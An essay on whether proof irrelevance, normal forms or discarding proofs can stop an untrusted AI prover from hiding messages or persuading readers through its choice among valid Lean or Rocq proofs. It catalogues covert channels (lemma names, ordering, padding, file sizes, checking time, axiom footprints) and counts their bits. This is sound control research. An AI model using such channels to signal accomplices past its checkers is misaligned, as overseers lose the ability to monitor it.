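# Can proof irrelevance, normal forms or discarding proofs remove an AI prover's freedom to choose among valid proofs?

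## Proofs as data and the freedom to choose among them

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step and accepts or rejects them. The user writes both the claim and its proof in a formal language. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two such systems. People used to write nearly all of these proofs by hand, slowly, but AI systems now produce them in bulk. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) describes an OpenAI release from October 2026 that held 721 machine-generated manuscripts, about 42% of them with a Lean version of the main result.

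Mechanical checking lets people use such proofs without trusting whatever wrote them. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, compare a formal proof to a cryptographic certificate. The search that found the proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, because a small checker determines whether the proof is accepted. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use "untrusted" to describe powerful provers that face a weaker but trusted verifier. Here, an untrusted prover is an AI whose outputs count only if a trusted program checks them, and whose motives nobody assumes to be good. Lean's reference manual similarly classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious".

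Checking a proof settles whether it is valid, but the prover still chooses which valid proof to submit. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a hostile genie that must hand over a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and pointed out that the proof could be perfectly valid "but still contain an encoding of some terrible threat". A commenter under the post described the remedy as "taking away all degrees of freedom besides correctness". Whether anyone can do that to a formal proof, and with what drawbacks, depends on what exactly a proof is and who can see it.

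### One theorem, two proofs

Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, proves as an example that if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds. Here is a direct proof.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and `h` is a name for the assumption that p ∧ q holds. `h.left` extracts a proof of p from `h`, `h.right` extracts a proof of q, and `And.intro` joins two proofs into a proof of the combined claim. The second version uses the same steps but names the intermediate facts.

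```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  have hp : p := h.left
  have hq : q := h.right
  And.intro hq hp
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, the formal sentence that needs proof, together with the definitions it depends on. It is identical in the two versions. No checker can determine whether a statement captures what its author had in mind, as Freer and Subramanian stress, so a trusted party has to write it or at least read it closely. Lean's comparator tool then takes the statement from a file that the user wrote in a safe environment and confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

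What follows `:=` turns into a proof term, an expression that a computer can check. Lean relies on a correspondence between proofs and programs under which a proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. The direct version has the term `And.intro h.right h.left`. The version with named facts has a longer one:

```
(fun hp => (fun hq => And.intro hq hp) h.right) h.left
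```

This term builds a function that works for any proof of p, then immediately applies it to the one proof of p available, and does the same for q. Logicians call this a detour, or a cut. The proof establishes a lemma and uses it at once, so one could instead write the lemma's proof where the lemma is used. Lean keeps the detour and, according to the university course *Introduction to Lean*, never simplifies a stored proof in this way.

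The kernel is the small trusted program that accepts or rejects proof terms. Lean's reference kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++. It works out what a term proves and compares the result with the statement, and it accepts both terms above. It has no access to the file that the user typed. Most people write Lean with tactics, which are commands that build the term for them. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) notes that "The kernel never sees the tactics." Freer and Subramanian give three differently written proofs of this same theorem that all produce the same term. Some of a prover's choices are therefore missing from the term that the kernel checks, though they remain in the file.

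### Where the choices come from

A prover can exercise this freedom most easily in its choice of names. It can call an intermediate fact `hp`, `x` or anything else without affecting the proof's validity, because the kernel identifies a local assumption by its position. If a proof has ten named facts and the prover picks each name from a list of sixteen, the names alone carry 40 bits. Names also already make AI proofs look strange. Aryal trained a simple statistical model on the text of mathlib, Lean's main human-written library, and used it to measure how unpredictable OpenAI's Lean files were. The files scored 7.00 bits per token, against 5.15 for mathlib text that the model had not seen. Names of lemmas, hypotheses and definitions made up 76% of the gap. An auditor looking for odd names would presumably find them throughout AI proofs, whether or not they carried a message.

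Order is another. Ten lemmas that do not depend on one another can stand in 3,628,800 different orders, which is nearly 22 bits.

A prover can also add detours to a proof. It can state a lemma separately or fold it into the place where it is used, which gives one bit of choice per lemma, and it can add lemmas the proof doesn't need. AI provers often do this without any malicious purpose. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than they would have been without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. Other developers train models to remove the padding. By Aryal's account, one such system, *ProofOptimizer* (2025), more than halves the length of proofs on competition benchmarks. Because a prover can always add another useless lemma, a provable statement has infinitely many valid proofs unless somebody caps the length.

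Finally, a theorem can have proofs that rest on different ideas. Nikolaou mentions a catalogue of more than two hundred proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem in number theory. Nikolaou also wrote out five formal proofs that no finite set contains all the primes. Three are versions of Euclid's argument: a plain one (74 nodes when drawn as a tree), one with a lemma split off (94 nodes) and one with a step spelled out in more detail (119 nodes). The other two use Goldbach's Fermat numbers and Furstenberg's topology. Nikolaou then scored the similarity of pairs of trees by how many edits it takes to turn one into the other, on a scale where 1 means identical. Plain Euclid scored 0.512 against Euclid with a lemma split off, 0.500 against Goldbach and 0.514 against Furstenberg. So at the level of raw terms, a cosmetic rewrite changes a proof about as much as a new idea does, and a prover with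 only one idea still has many proofs to choose from.

### Hidden messages and persuasion

People worry about two different uses of that room, and they call for different audiences.

A hidden message needs a receiver who knows the code. Suppose the prover and an accomplice have agreed that two lemmas in alphabetical order mean 0 and in reverse order mean 1. Everyone else sees an ordinary proof. This is steganography, the hiding of a message inside something that looks innocent. The classical definition requires the carrier to be statistically indistinguishable from innocent examples, which presupposes that somebody knows what innocent examples look like, and for AI output nobody really does. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, define it by its effects instead. Pick a task, let the intended receiver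 attempt it with and without the message, and call the improvement I_rec. Let a trusted outsider of similar ability, who does not know the code, do the same, and call that improvement I_sen. The steganographic gap is

I_rec − I_sen

and a message counts as steganographic, for that task and that outsider, when the gap is positive. In one of their experiments a language model learned to keep track of coin flips while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its written reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. For an outsider model without the codewords, 92% of that benefit was out of reach; for one that knew two of the four words, 29%.

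The steganographic capacity of a proof is the maximum number of bits a prover could hide in its choice of proof for a receiver who knows the code. It does not depend on whether such a receiver exists.

A prover can persuade a human reader without using a code. It could name a lemma `safe_to_run_without_review`, or choose, among several correct arguments, the one that makes a risky design look natural. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, warns about inputs that are logically sound but meant to fool the operator, for instance through Unicode lookalikes that hide a changed definition. Persuasive capacity is how far the prover's choice of content could change what a human reader believes or does. The steganographic gap does not measure this. Anwar and colleagues also trained a model to write loan summaries whose tone revealed the applicant's nationality.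 Any capable reader could pick up the tone, so the outsider predicted the loan decision as well as the receiver did (88% each) and no positive gap appeared. A proof that sways all readers equally would also show no positive gap.

Detection looks like a poor defence. *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker et al.) cites results showing that hidden communication is always possible in a system with some entropy, meaning some unpredictability in what the parties send, and that no observer can reliably detect it. For a family of cryptographic protocols, the paper removes the entropy instead. After an honest set-up phase, no feasible strategy can produce two different transcripts that an observer would accept, and the paper derives from this uniqueness that a sender cannot get even one hidden bit across. The same idea carries over to formal proofs.

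### Counting what is left

Fix a statement S and let V be the set of its valid proofs. Let f be whatever a trusted party does to a proof before an observer sees anything, so that when the prover picks the proof v, the observer receives f(v). Write |f(V)| for the number of different values that f takes as v runs over all of V. Then

residual bits ≤ log₂ |f(V)|

and the choice is erased for that observer exactly when f is constant, that is, when the observer receives the same thing whichever valid proof the prover supplied.

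The bound comes from quantitative information flow, the study of how much a program's output reveals about its secret input. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that the capacity of a program, viewed as a channel from input to output, is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The output's entropy cannot exceed this capacity, and equals it when the output depends only on the input and all outputs are equally likely.

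The worst-case leak is the right measure here, even though the average is often far smaller, because an untrusted prover chooses the distribution that the average depends on. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) shows how much that distribution matters. Checking a guess against a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, since the answer is nearly always "wrong". If the inputs make both answers equally likely, the same check leaks a full bit.

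The swap theorem gives a small example. Suppose the prover uses only the version with named facts and makes three binary choices: which of the two `have` lines comes first, whether the names are `hp` and `hq` or `a` and `b`, and whether to add a redundant line that proves p again. These choices give eight possible files, and Lean accepts all of them.

| What the trusted party does (f) | Different outputs | Residual bits |
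|---|---|---|
| Passes the file on unchanged | 8 | 3 |
| Replaces the names with standard ones, which merges the files in pairs | 4 | 2 |
| Reports only "valid" | 1 | 0 |

If the proof file is passed on unchanged, an accomplice can read a three-bit message from it. Replacing the names with standard ones removes the bit they carried, but the order of the lines and the spare line still carry the other two. If only the verdict is passed on, the accomplice can't read any of the message.

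Two bits sound harmless, but they add up. A prover that supplies a thousand theorems at two bits each can send 2,000 bits, enough for a short paragraph of text, while a thousand times zero is still zero. Nor does a low count say much about persuasion. A reader who could receive only two different proofs might still find one of them far more convincing, and a prover that knows this has real influence with a single bit. Only a constant f removes both dangers at once, because then neither an accomplice nor a reader gets anything that depended on the prover's choice among valid proofs. (A prover that withholds its proof altogether sends a signal of another sort.)

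### Three methods and four observers

Three methods might make f constant, or closer to constant. Proof irrelevance, a principle built into some logics, including Lean's, makes any two proofs of the same statement equal. Normalization rewrites a proof step by step until no detours remain, so proofs that differed only in their detours become identical. In the bluntest method, a trusted checker reads the proof, reports whether it is valid and deletes it.

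How well each one works depends on what the observer sees. For a person who sees only the verdict, f is constant. But a person who opens the file sees everything the prover put there, including names and comments that don't affect the logic.

Other programs fall in between. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that once a statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters, but concedes two practical exceptions, one of which is the work of repairing proofs after the code they describe has changed. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) measured something close to this. The study took several valid Lean proofs of the same task from the same AI prover and re-checked each against rewritten versions of the program. On 54% to 71% of the tasks with more than one valid proof, depending on the prover, at least one rewritten version broke some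 of the proofs but not others. An observer who sees only whether a proof passes or fails on each of k versions could therefore receive up to k bits.

The kernel has to read the whole proof term to check it, so during the check it is exposed to everything the prover chose. After the check, Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as definitionally equal, and no later theorem can depend on which one the prover sent.

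## How proof irrelevance makes all proofs of a statement equal

A kernel spends much of its time checking whether two expressions mean the same thing. If a user has a proof about 2 + 2 and needs one about 4, the kernel reduces 2 + 2 to 4 and finds that the two match. Logicians call this definitional equality, and the kernel checks it without being given a proof.

Proof irrelevance is one more rule about which expressions count as equal. Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation*, give it in this form, apart from the choice of letters:

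```
Γ ⊢ P : Prop      Γ ⊢ h : P      Γ ⊢ h' : P
--------------------------------------------
              Γ ⊢ h ≡ h' : P
```

Γ is the list of assumptions in force, the colon means "has type", Prop is the type of all propositions, and ≡ is definitional equality. The bottom line follows from the conditions above it, so if P is a proposition and h and h' are both proofs of P, then h and h' are definitionally equal. The rule doesn't change how terms compute. The kernel doesn't turn h into h', but it accepts either one in place of the other.

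Lennon-Bertrand (2025) points out in *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* that the kernels of Lean and Rocq keep no record of types while they compare two terms. When Lean's kernel reaches two terms that look different, it therefore has to work out the type of one of them first. If that type is a proposition, the kernel works out the type of the other term and compares the two types. If the types agree, the kernel treats the terms as equal without comparing their contents. The two proofs of `swap` pass this test immediately, as would a proof ten thousand times as long.

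Werner (2008), in *On the Strength of Proof-Irrelevant Type Theories*, describes another way to build such a check, which replaces every proof inside two terms with one fixed symbol, ε, before comparing them. Werner proves that two terms are equal under the relaxed rule exactly when their ε-versions are equal by ordinary computation. Every valid proof of P becomes the same ε, so no residual bits remain in the ε-versions.

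### An axiom or a built-in rule

A logic can also state the principle as an axiom. *An Intuitionistic Set-theoretical Model of Fully Dependent CCω* (2020) writes it as a formula:

∀ P : Prop. ∀ p₁, p₂ : P. p₁ = p₂

An axiom of proof irrelevance has nearly the same content as a built-in rule, but the user has to apply the axiom explicitly. Werner's example is a function that reads entry i of an array of length n and requires a proof that i < n. Suppose two calls pass the same i with different proofs. The built-in rule lets the kernel treat the two calls as equal automatically. Without it, the user needs a separate argument that the result doesn't depend on the proof, and has to invoke that argument repeatedly.

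An axiom also does not compute. Programs sometimes use an equation to convert a value from one type to another, for instance from arrays of length m + p to arrays of length p + m. Rocq runs such a conversion only once the equation's proof reduces to the standard proof that a thing equals itself. A proof that ends in an axiom never reduces to that standard proof, so the conversion does not run.

Many Rocq users have proof irrelevance without adding it as an axiom, because it follows from excluded middle (every proposition is true or false). *Notes on axiomatising Hurkens's Paradox* (2015) presents Thierry Coquand's proof that excluded middle for Rocq's Prop implies that each proposition has at most one proof. Excluded middle makes Prop behave like a universe with only two values. A proposition with two distinct proofs could then encode all of Prop, which leads to a contradiction by a known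 paradox.

The idea is about as old as proof assistants. Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built the early system Automath, proposed "irrelevance of proofs" and included it in a variant called AUT-4 in the 1970s. According to Abel, Coquand and Pagano (2011), in *A Modular Type-Checking Algorithm for Type Theory with Singleton Types*, the purpose was to make formalising mathematics less laborious. The proof assistant PVS instead has no proof objects. Its subset types contain the elements of a type that satisfy some condition, with no proof attached. The drawback is that no algorithm can decide in general whether an expression has a given type. Werner wanted the convenience of PVS without that drawback, so he kept proofs as objects but had definitional equality ignore them.

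Gilbert, Cockx and colleagues (2019) warn in *Definitional Proof-Irrelevance without K* that a naive built-in rule for proof irrelevance either makes type checking undecidable or forces new principles on the user. One such principle is that an equation never has two different proofs. This contradicts univalence, an axiom that some mathematicians want because it lets a type equal itself in several distinct ways. The researchers avoid both problems by adding a separate universe of proof-irrelevant propositions, which they implement in Rocq and in Agda, another proof assistant.

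Current systems therefore offer several versions.

| Feature | Does the system treat h and h' as equal by itself? | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's `Prop` | Yes | Ordinary theorems live here |
| Rocq's `Prop` | No | Compatible with the axiom, which users can add |
| Rocq's `SProp` | Yes | The universe from Gilbert and colleagues |
| Agda's `Prop` | Yes | A similar universe |
| Agda's irrelevance annotations | Yes, for marked arguments | The programmer marks an argument, and Agda ignores it when comparing calls |

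Developers disagree about which version is best. Lean developer Gabriel Ebner, replying to Massot (2018) in the Lean community forum thread *Proof irrelevance*, found the Gilbert paper "not very exciting" because its universe doesn't let users convert values along equations. Lean does, but it also lets programs compute with proofs that a recursion terminates, which Ebner notes makes Lean's type checking undecidable. Felicissimo, Leray and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Proof Irrelevance Made Accessible*, have since given two consistent designs that allow such termination proofs to a controlled extent, and implemented them in Rocq.

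According to *Erased Postulates, Identity Types and Quotients* (2026), Sterling and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a special universe is the wrong tool. In their view, any type should count as a proposition once someone has proved that all its elements are equal. This definition covers more types, but users have to cite the equality by hand. The dispute matters little for controlling an untrusted prover, because under either definition no function within the theory can distinguish a proposition's elements.

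### Why a program may not take a proof apart

The rule would wreck the logic if programs could inspect proofs freely. Take the statement "True or True". It has a proof that picks the left side and a proof that picks the right. Suppose a program f could return `true` for the left proof and `false` for the right one. The rule makes the two proofs equal, so

true ≡ f(left) ≡ f(right) ≡ false

and from there anything follows. Existence claims raise the same problem. One proof of "some number is even" uses 2 as its witness and another uses 4, so a program that returned the witness would show that 2 equals 4.

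*The Rooster and the Syntactic Bracket* (2013) gives both programs as examples of what Rocq's type checker rejects. Rocq rejects them even though its Prop doesn't make proofs equal. *The Multiverse* (2021) explains that this ban keeps Prop compatible with proof irrelevance without imposing it. The ban also matters for hidden messages, because a prover asked for "A or B" when both are true can send one bit by choosing which side to prove, and a program that could tell which side was proved would receive that bit.

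Some proofs are safe to take apart. Rocq lets a program match on a proof and return data if the proposition's definition has at most one constructor (one basic way to build a proof) and every argument of that constructor is itself a proof. Several common propositions qualify:

- "False" has no constructors. A program that holds a proof of it is in a branch that can never run.
- "A and B" has one constructor, which takes a proof of A and a proof of B. Matching yields two more proofs, and the program can't read those either.
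- An equation has one constructor, the proof that a thing equals itself.
- Termination proofs have one constructor, whose argument is a family of smaller termination proofs.

In each case the outcome of the match is known in advance, so the match gives the program no information. Lean's version of the exception is slightly wider because it also allows an argument that is data, if the statement already fixes its value.

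Werner's theory can evaluate a match on an equality proof without examining the proof. When a program uses a proof that a = b to convert a value, the theory checks whether a and b are definitionally equal and, if they are, returns the value unchanged.

Lean's axiom of choice does not let a program recover the prover's witness. The axiom takes a proof that something exists and returns an object of the required kind. By the irrelevance rule, it returns equal objects for all proofs of the same claim, even those built on different witnesses. A user can prove that the object has the stated property, but the object need not be the witness that the prover wrote down. Lean's compiler also rejects programs whose output depends on the axiom.

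### Even numbers with proofs attached

Many programs need a value together with a guarantee about it. In Lean one can express "an even number" as a pair of a number n and a proof that n is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem direct : IsEven 4 := ⟨2, rfl⟩

theorem padded : IsEven 4 :=
  have two : IsEven 2 := ⟨1, rfl⟩
  ⟨2, rfl⟩

def a : {n : Nat // IsEven n} := ⟨4, direct⟩
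def b : {n : Nat // IsEven n} := ⟨4, padded⟩

example : a = b := rfl
```

`IsEven n` means that n is twice some k. The theorem `direct` gives k = 2 and uses `rfl` ("true by definitional equality") to have Lean check the arithmetic. `padded` does the same but first proves, unnecessarily, that 2 is even. The last line has the kernel check whether the pairs a and b are definitionally equal, and the check succeeds. The kernel unfolds both names, matches 4 with 4, determines that `direct` and `padded` both prove `IsEven 4`, and stops.

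Without proof irrelevance, as Werner notes, two such pairs are equal only if both their numbers and their proofs are equal. Users then have to define a looser equality that ignores the proofs, and prove that every function they write respects it. In Rocq's ordinary Prop, the last line of the example would in general need the axiom or a separate argument about proofs of evenness.

With proof irrelevance, any function that takes an even number gives the same result for a and b, and no theorem can distinguish them. Rocq's manual illustrates this for SProp with a short theorem stating that if a property holds of one proof x of a strict proposition, it holds of every other proof y. The proof is a single step, because evidence that the property holds of x already counts as evidence that it holds of y.

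*Refinement Types for Logical Frameworks and Their Interpretation as Proof Irrelevance* (Lovas and Pfenning, 2010) translates a system in which the even numbers are a built-in subset of the naturals into one where evenness is a predicate with its own proofs. Types in these systems can mention terms, so a translated type might have depended on which proof of evenness was used, which would have made the translation wrong. Lovas and Pfenning prevented this by using proof irrelevance to hide which proof was used.

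The number itself stays visible. If the prover is free to choose which even number to supply, a program can tell 4 from 6.

### The guarantee as a theorem

Computer security researchers call this sort of guarantee non-interference. A system has it if users without clearance can't detect changes in secret data (here, the choice of proof) by watching what programs do.

> Let P be a proposition with proofs h and h', and let f be a program that takes a proof of P and returns a natural number. If f(h) evaluates to m and f(h') evaluates to n, then m = n.

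When the rule is part of definitional equality, it gives h ≡ h'. Applying the same function to equal arguments gives equal results, so f(h) ≡ f(h') and therefore m ≡ n. In a consistent theory two different numerals are never equal, so m and n are the same number. This assumes that both evaluations reach a numeral, since evaluation can get stuck on an axiom, and in Lean it can also fail to finish. A trusted party also has to fix f beforehand, because a prover that writes both f and h can make f return anything.

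This covers evaluation inside the theory. Compiled code needs a separate theorem because a compiler translates the program into a language with different rules. These compilers generally remove proofs, a step called erasure, and several groups have proved that erasure is harmless.

For Rocq, Pierre Letouzey gave the original argument on paper in 2004. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) recounts how the MetaCoq project later formalised it in Rocq itself. According to *Touring the MetaCoq Project (Invited Paper)* (2021), the verified procedure deletes all types and replaces all propositional content with a box, □. Its correctness theorem covers any well-typed term t. If t evaluates to a value v, then the erased version of t evaluates to a value that behaves the same as v. Non-interference follows in one step. Write E for erasure. Then

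E(f h) = E(f) □ = E(f h')

so the two programs are identical after erasure and must return the same number. Further verified compilers, CertiCoq and CompCert, can carry the erased program down to assembly code.

Rocq's usual extraction to OCaml or Haskell takes more steps. Those languages have weaker type systems, so the extractor sometimes has to insert an instruction that overrides OCaml's type checker. *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) observes that anyone who runs extracted code is trusting the extractor as well as the kernel.

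Abel, Danielsson and Eriksson (2026), in *A Graded Modal Dependent Type Theory with Erasure, Formalized*, use Agda to prove a similar result for a theory in which every variable carries a grade. A variable has grade 0 if the program doesn't need it at run time. They prove that variables of grade 0 don't occur in the extracted program, and that a program returning a natural number has the same value before and after extraction. So if a proof enters a program only through a variable of grade 0, the compiled code is the same for every proof. In languages that evaluate arguments before calling a function, dropping the proof argument altogether could set off code that loops or crashes, so it has to be replaced with a dummy value, which is always the same and therefore carries no information.

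These theorems have conditions. Abel and colleagues allow a program to use unproved assumptions if these are consistent and appear only in erased positions. The result does not hold if the assumptions are inconsistent, and according to Rocq's manual, such assumptions can make extracted programs wrong or non-terminating.

Erasure is also weaker than proof irrelevance in one respect. In the theory of Abel and colleagues, grades have no effect on definitional equality, so the type checker can still distinguish two arguments that the compiler erases. Programmers sometimes want this. *A Dependent Dependency Calculus (Extended Version)* (Choudhury, Eades and Weirich, 2022) gives the example of lists whose type records their length. The compiler can erase the length before the program runs, but if the type checker ignored it too, lists of length 0 and length 1 would have the same type.

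Choudhury and colleagues treat both kinds of irrelevance as questions of security clearance, and their non-interference theorem, which they checked in Rocq, is the most detailed of these results. Two programs look the same to an observer at a given level if they agree in every part the observer may see; they may differ elsewhere. By this theorem, if two programs look the same and one takes a step of evaluation, the other can take a step too, and the results again look the same. The programs therefore match step for step to the end, so even an observer who counted the steps would learn nothing about the hidden parts. Choudhury and colleagues also prove that programs that look the same become identical once erasure has replaced the hidden parts with a dummy, which is the condition for zero residual bits, with erasure as f.

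### Which observers this covers

These theorems apply to two kinds of observer. The first is any program written inside the theory that takes a proof and returns data. *Type Classes for Mathematics in Type Theory* (2011) makes this point for Rocq's Prop, where changing a proof "can never affect the result of value computations", although Rocq doesn't treat the proofs as equal. The second is anyone who runs or reads compiled code from which a correct compiler has removed the proofs. The prover's choice among valid proofs of a fixed statement makes no difference to either observer. The compiler results hold for Rocq's verified erasure and the research languages above. Lean's compiler also removes proofs, but these theorems don't cover it.

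The theorems don't cover anything that handles the proof as text or as a data structure. Werner suggests that a proof checker built on this theory should store two copies of every theorem. The kernel uses one copy for comparisons, with ε in place of its proofs. The other is the full proof term, which users can print or check again.

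## Why equal proofs still differ as files

Proof irrelevance makes proofs of the same proposition equal, but it doesn't delete any of them. The non-interference theorems limit what a program inside the theory can learn from a proof. The main objection to relying on proof irrelevance alone is that an accomplice can still open the stored term and read any choices that remain in it.

A second experiment by Nikolaou, this time in Lean, shows how much equal proofs can still differ. It used 19 proofs of three theorems, plus three copies with only the variable names changed. The kernel compared every pair of proofs of the same theorem and found all 70 pairs definitionally equal. A metaprogram, which is a Lean program that handles other Lean code as data, then measured the same proofs and gave very different results for them. Here are five of the proofs that no finite set contains all the primes.

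| Proof | Tokens in the source | Nodes in the term | Constants it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid, by contradiction | 211 | 62 | 5,435 |
| Citation of mathlib's Euclid-style theorem | 56 | 31 | 3,667 |
| Goldbach's Fermat numbers | 184 | 104 | 6,145 |
| Furstenberg's topology | 869 | 116 | 5,842 |
| Divergence of the sum of 1/p | 50 | 21 | 16,247 |

Any one of these columns tells the five proofs apart. An observer who receives a single number therefore gets log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, from a prover that chooses among the proofs.

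### A hidden number that comes back

Elements of a type can be provably equal without losing the information that distinguishes them. Nicolai Kraus's blog post *The Truncation Map |_| : ℕ -> ‖ℕ‖ is nearly Invertible* (2013) shows how to recover a number from an element of a type whose elements are all provably equal. The construction uses homotopy type theory, a family of logics built around univalence.

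Propositional truncation turns a type X into a new type ‖X‖. Each x in X gives an element |x| of ‖X‖, and any two elements of ‖X‖ are provably equal. Even so, a number n can be recovered from |n|, which should reveal only that some number exists. Kraus presents this as a magic trick in which a volunteer thinks of a number n and hands over |n|, and the magician announces that n was 17.

No ordinary function from ‖ℕ‖ to ℕ can do this, because equal inputs give equal outputs. Kraus gets round the obstacle by putting the number inside a larger object:

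1. Pair the type ℕ with one of its elements, as in (ℕ, 17).
2. Prove that any two such pairs are equal. The function that swaps 0 and 17 and leaves every other number alone is a reversible map from ℕ to itself. Univalence turns it into an equation ℕ = ℕ that carries 17 to 0, so (ℕ, 17) = (ℕ, 0).
3. Let C be the type of all such pairs that come with a proof of being equal to (ℕ, 0). All elements of C are equal. Define f(n) as the pair (ℕ, n) together with its proof from step 2.
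4. Extend f to the truncation. The rules allow this for any function into a type whose elements are all equal. The extended function f′ satisfies f′(|n|) ≡ f(n), so the kernel computes one from the other.
5. Define myst(z) as the number half of the pair in f′(z). Then myst(|17|) ≡ 17.

The trick depends on the result type of `myst` varying with its input. `myst` returns an element of E(z), the type half of the pair in f′(z). When z is |17|, the type checker reduces E(z) to ℕ and accepts the output as an ordinary number. When z is an unknown element of ‖ℕ‖, E(z) doesn't reduce to a familiar type.

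The varying type also prevents a contradiction. If myst had a fixed result type, |0| = |1| would imply myst(|0|) = myst(|1|), and hence 0 = 1. But the two results belong to E(|0|) and E(|1|), so comparing them requires converting one along the equation between those types. That equation comes from the swap of 0 and 1, so the comparison proves only that the swap sends 0 to 1.

Kraus also wrote the construction for the proof assistant Agda, in *The Nearly-Inverse of the Truncation Map ∣_∣ : ℕ → ∥ℕ∥* (2013). The file defines 17 in a block that later code can't refer to, and makes only |17| available outside it. When the user asks Agda to evaluate `myst` on |17|, Agda prints 17. Kraus also hid a second number, postulated by name without a value, and Agda printed the name. The original proof needs a type like ℕ, in which any element can be swapped with any other. *Truncation magic trick* (dwarn,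 2023) gives a version that works for every type.

### Whether the map is "nearly invertible"

A few months later, after a discussion with the mathematician David Spivak, Jason Gross replied in *Composition is not what you think it is!* (2014) that "nearly invertible" is a misnomer. He uses a smaller example that hides a Boolean. The hidden values are two points, zero and one, with an equation between them. `myst` returns true at zero and false at one. Its result type is Bool at both points, but the equation corresponds to negation, which swaps true and false.

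In category theory, a function has one fixed target. `myst` becomes such a function if it returns the pair (z, myst(z)) instead. The pairs (zero, true) and (one, false) are provably equal, so this function doesn't separate the two hidden values. They can be told apart only by discarding z and reading the second component as a plain Boolean, which the type checker permits because the result type happens to reduce to Bool at both points. An inverse in the usual sense would be an ordinary function from the hidden value back to the original, and no such function exists.

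Mike Shulman, commenting under the reply, agreed with the mathematics but thought it missed the paradox, which is that one expects |x| to hide x and it doesn't. Shulman's point is the one that matters for hiding messages, because an accomplice only needs to recover the number, whether or not the method counts as an inverse. Kraus, Escardó and colleagues (2016) make much the same point in *Notions of Anonymous Existence in Martin-Löf Type Theory*, where they say that truncation hides information only from reasoning inside the theory. Somebody who imports z from another file can recover x by watching how z computes, without opening the file. The paradox does not depend on type-theoretic notation, since Swan (2024), in *A categorical formulation of Kraus' paradox*, proves a version in category theory for a broad class of maps that includes truncation.

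The trick works only on a z built from an actual number, not on a bare assumption that ‖ℕ‖ has an element. It also doesn't carry over to Lean's `Prop`. In homotopy type theory, the equality of |0| and |1| has to be proved, but in Lean it holds by definition, so a `myst` that returned 0 for one and 1 for the other would make 0 and 1 definitionally equal. Step 2 also fails in Lean because it needs univalence, which conflicts with Lean's rule that all proofs of an equation are equal. A commenter under Kraus's post showed that in any such theory, `myst` can exist only for types whose elements are already all equal.

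### Readers outside the theory

In Lean, then, an accomplice has to look at the proof from outside. There are plenty of ways to do that.

- The source file contains everything the prover typed.
- Lean can print the stored term, which still contains the detours and the names of any lemmas the prover added.
- A metaprogram reads the same term as a tree and can search it for an agreed pattern. Names can turn up here unexpectedly. Lean splits off parts of some proofs as auxiliary lemmas and names them after the main theorem, so Nikolaou's renamed copies looked different from their originals until the names were standardised.
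- File size is visible in a directory listing. A prover that can pad its file to any of 1,024 lengths sends ten bits to somebody who never opens it.
- Checking time depends on the proof too. If the prover can make the check take either one second or ten, anyone with a stopwatch receives a bit.

Replacing names with standard ones does nothing about the last two. A trusted party that publishes a log with file sizes and timings reveals part of the prover's choice, even if it keeps the proof secret.

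### The axiom footprint

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof depends on. Auditors use it to catch proofs that assume something illegitimate, so a careful checker might well forward its output. Here are two proofs of the same proposition.

```
theorem plain : True ∨ ¬True := Or.inl trivial
theorem roundabout : True ∨ ¬True := Classical.em True

example : plain = roundabout := rfl

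#print axioms plain       -- no axioms
#print axioms roundabout  -- propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound
```

`plain` proves the left side directly. `roundabout` uses excluded middle, which Lean derives from its three standard axioms: `propext` (propositions that imply each other are equal), `Classical.choice` (the axiom of choice) and `Quot.sound` (which Lean uses to merge equivalent objects into one). The kernel accepts the line equating the two proofs, but the command then prints different lists of axioms for them. If a checker permits only these three axioms, a footprint is one of at most eight subsets and carries at most three bits. The footprint can also influence a reader, since some mathematicians prefer proofs that avoid choice.

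A footprint can apparently change when nobody touches the file. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem for which Lean 4.35.0 prints the axioms `propext` and `Quot.sound`, while Lean 4.36.0 adds `Classical.choice`. The theorem says that if a computable test finds m % 2 equal to 0, then m % 2 is 0. Its proof relies on the test being reliable for natural numbers. Lean looks up a proof of that reliability automatically, and the newer release reportedly finds a different one, which uses choice. The theorem's meaning doesn't change. This account still needs confirming, because it comes from a single website whose pages are written by instances of an AI model. The Lean pull request it cites changes the same lookup but doesn't mention axioms.

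The website repaired its files by starting them with an axiom-free proof of the missing fact, which brought back the old footprints. A prover could presumably use the same switch on purpose, without changing the text of the theorem or its visible proof.

When a prover has no message to send, the axiom footprint may carry no information. All 19 of Nikolaou's Lean proofs, even a simple induction, print the same three axioms because mathlib's tactics and basic lemmas use them throughout. But a prover that uses the footprint to send a message can avoid those tactics.

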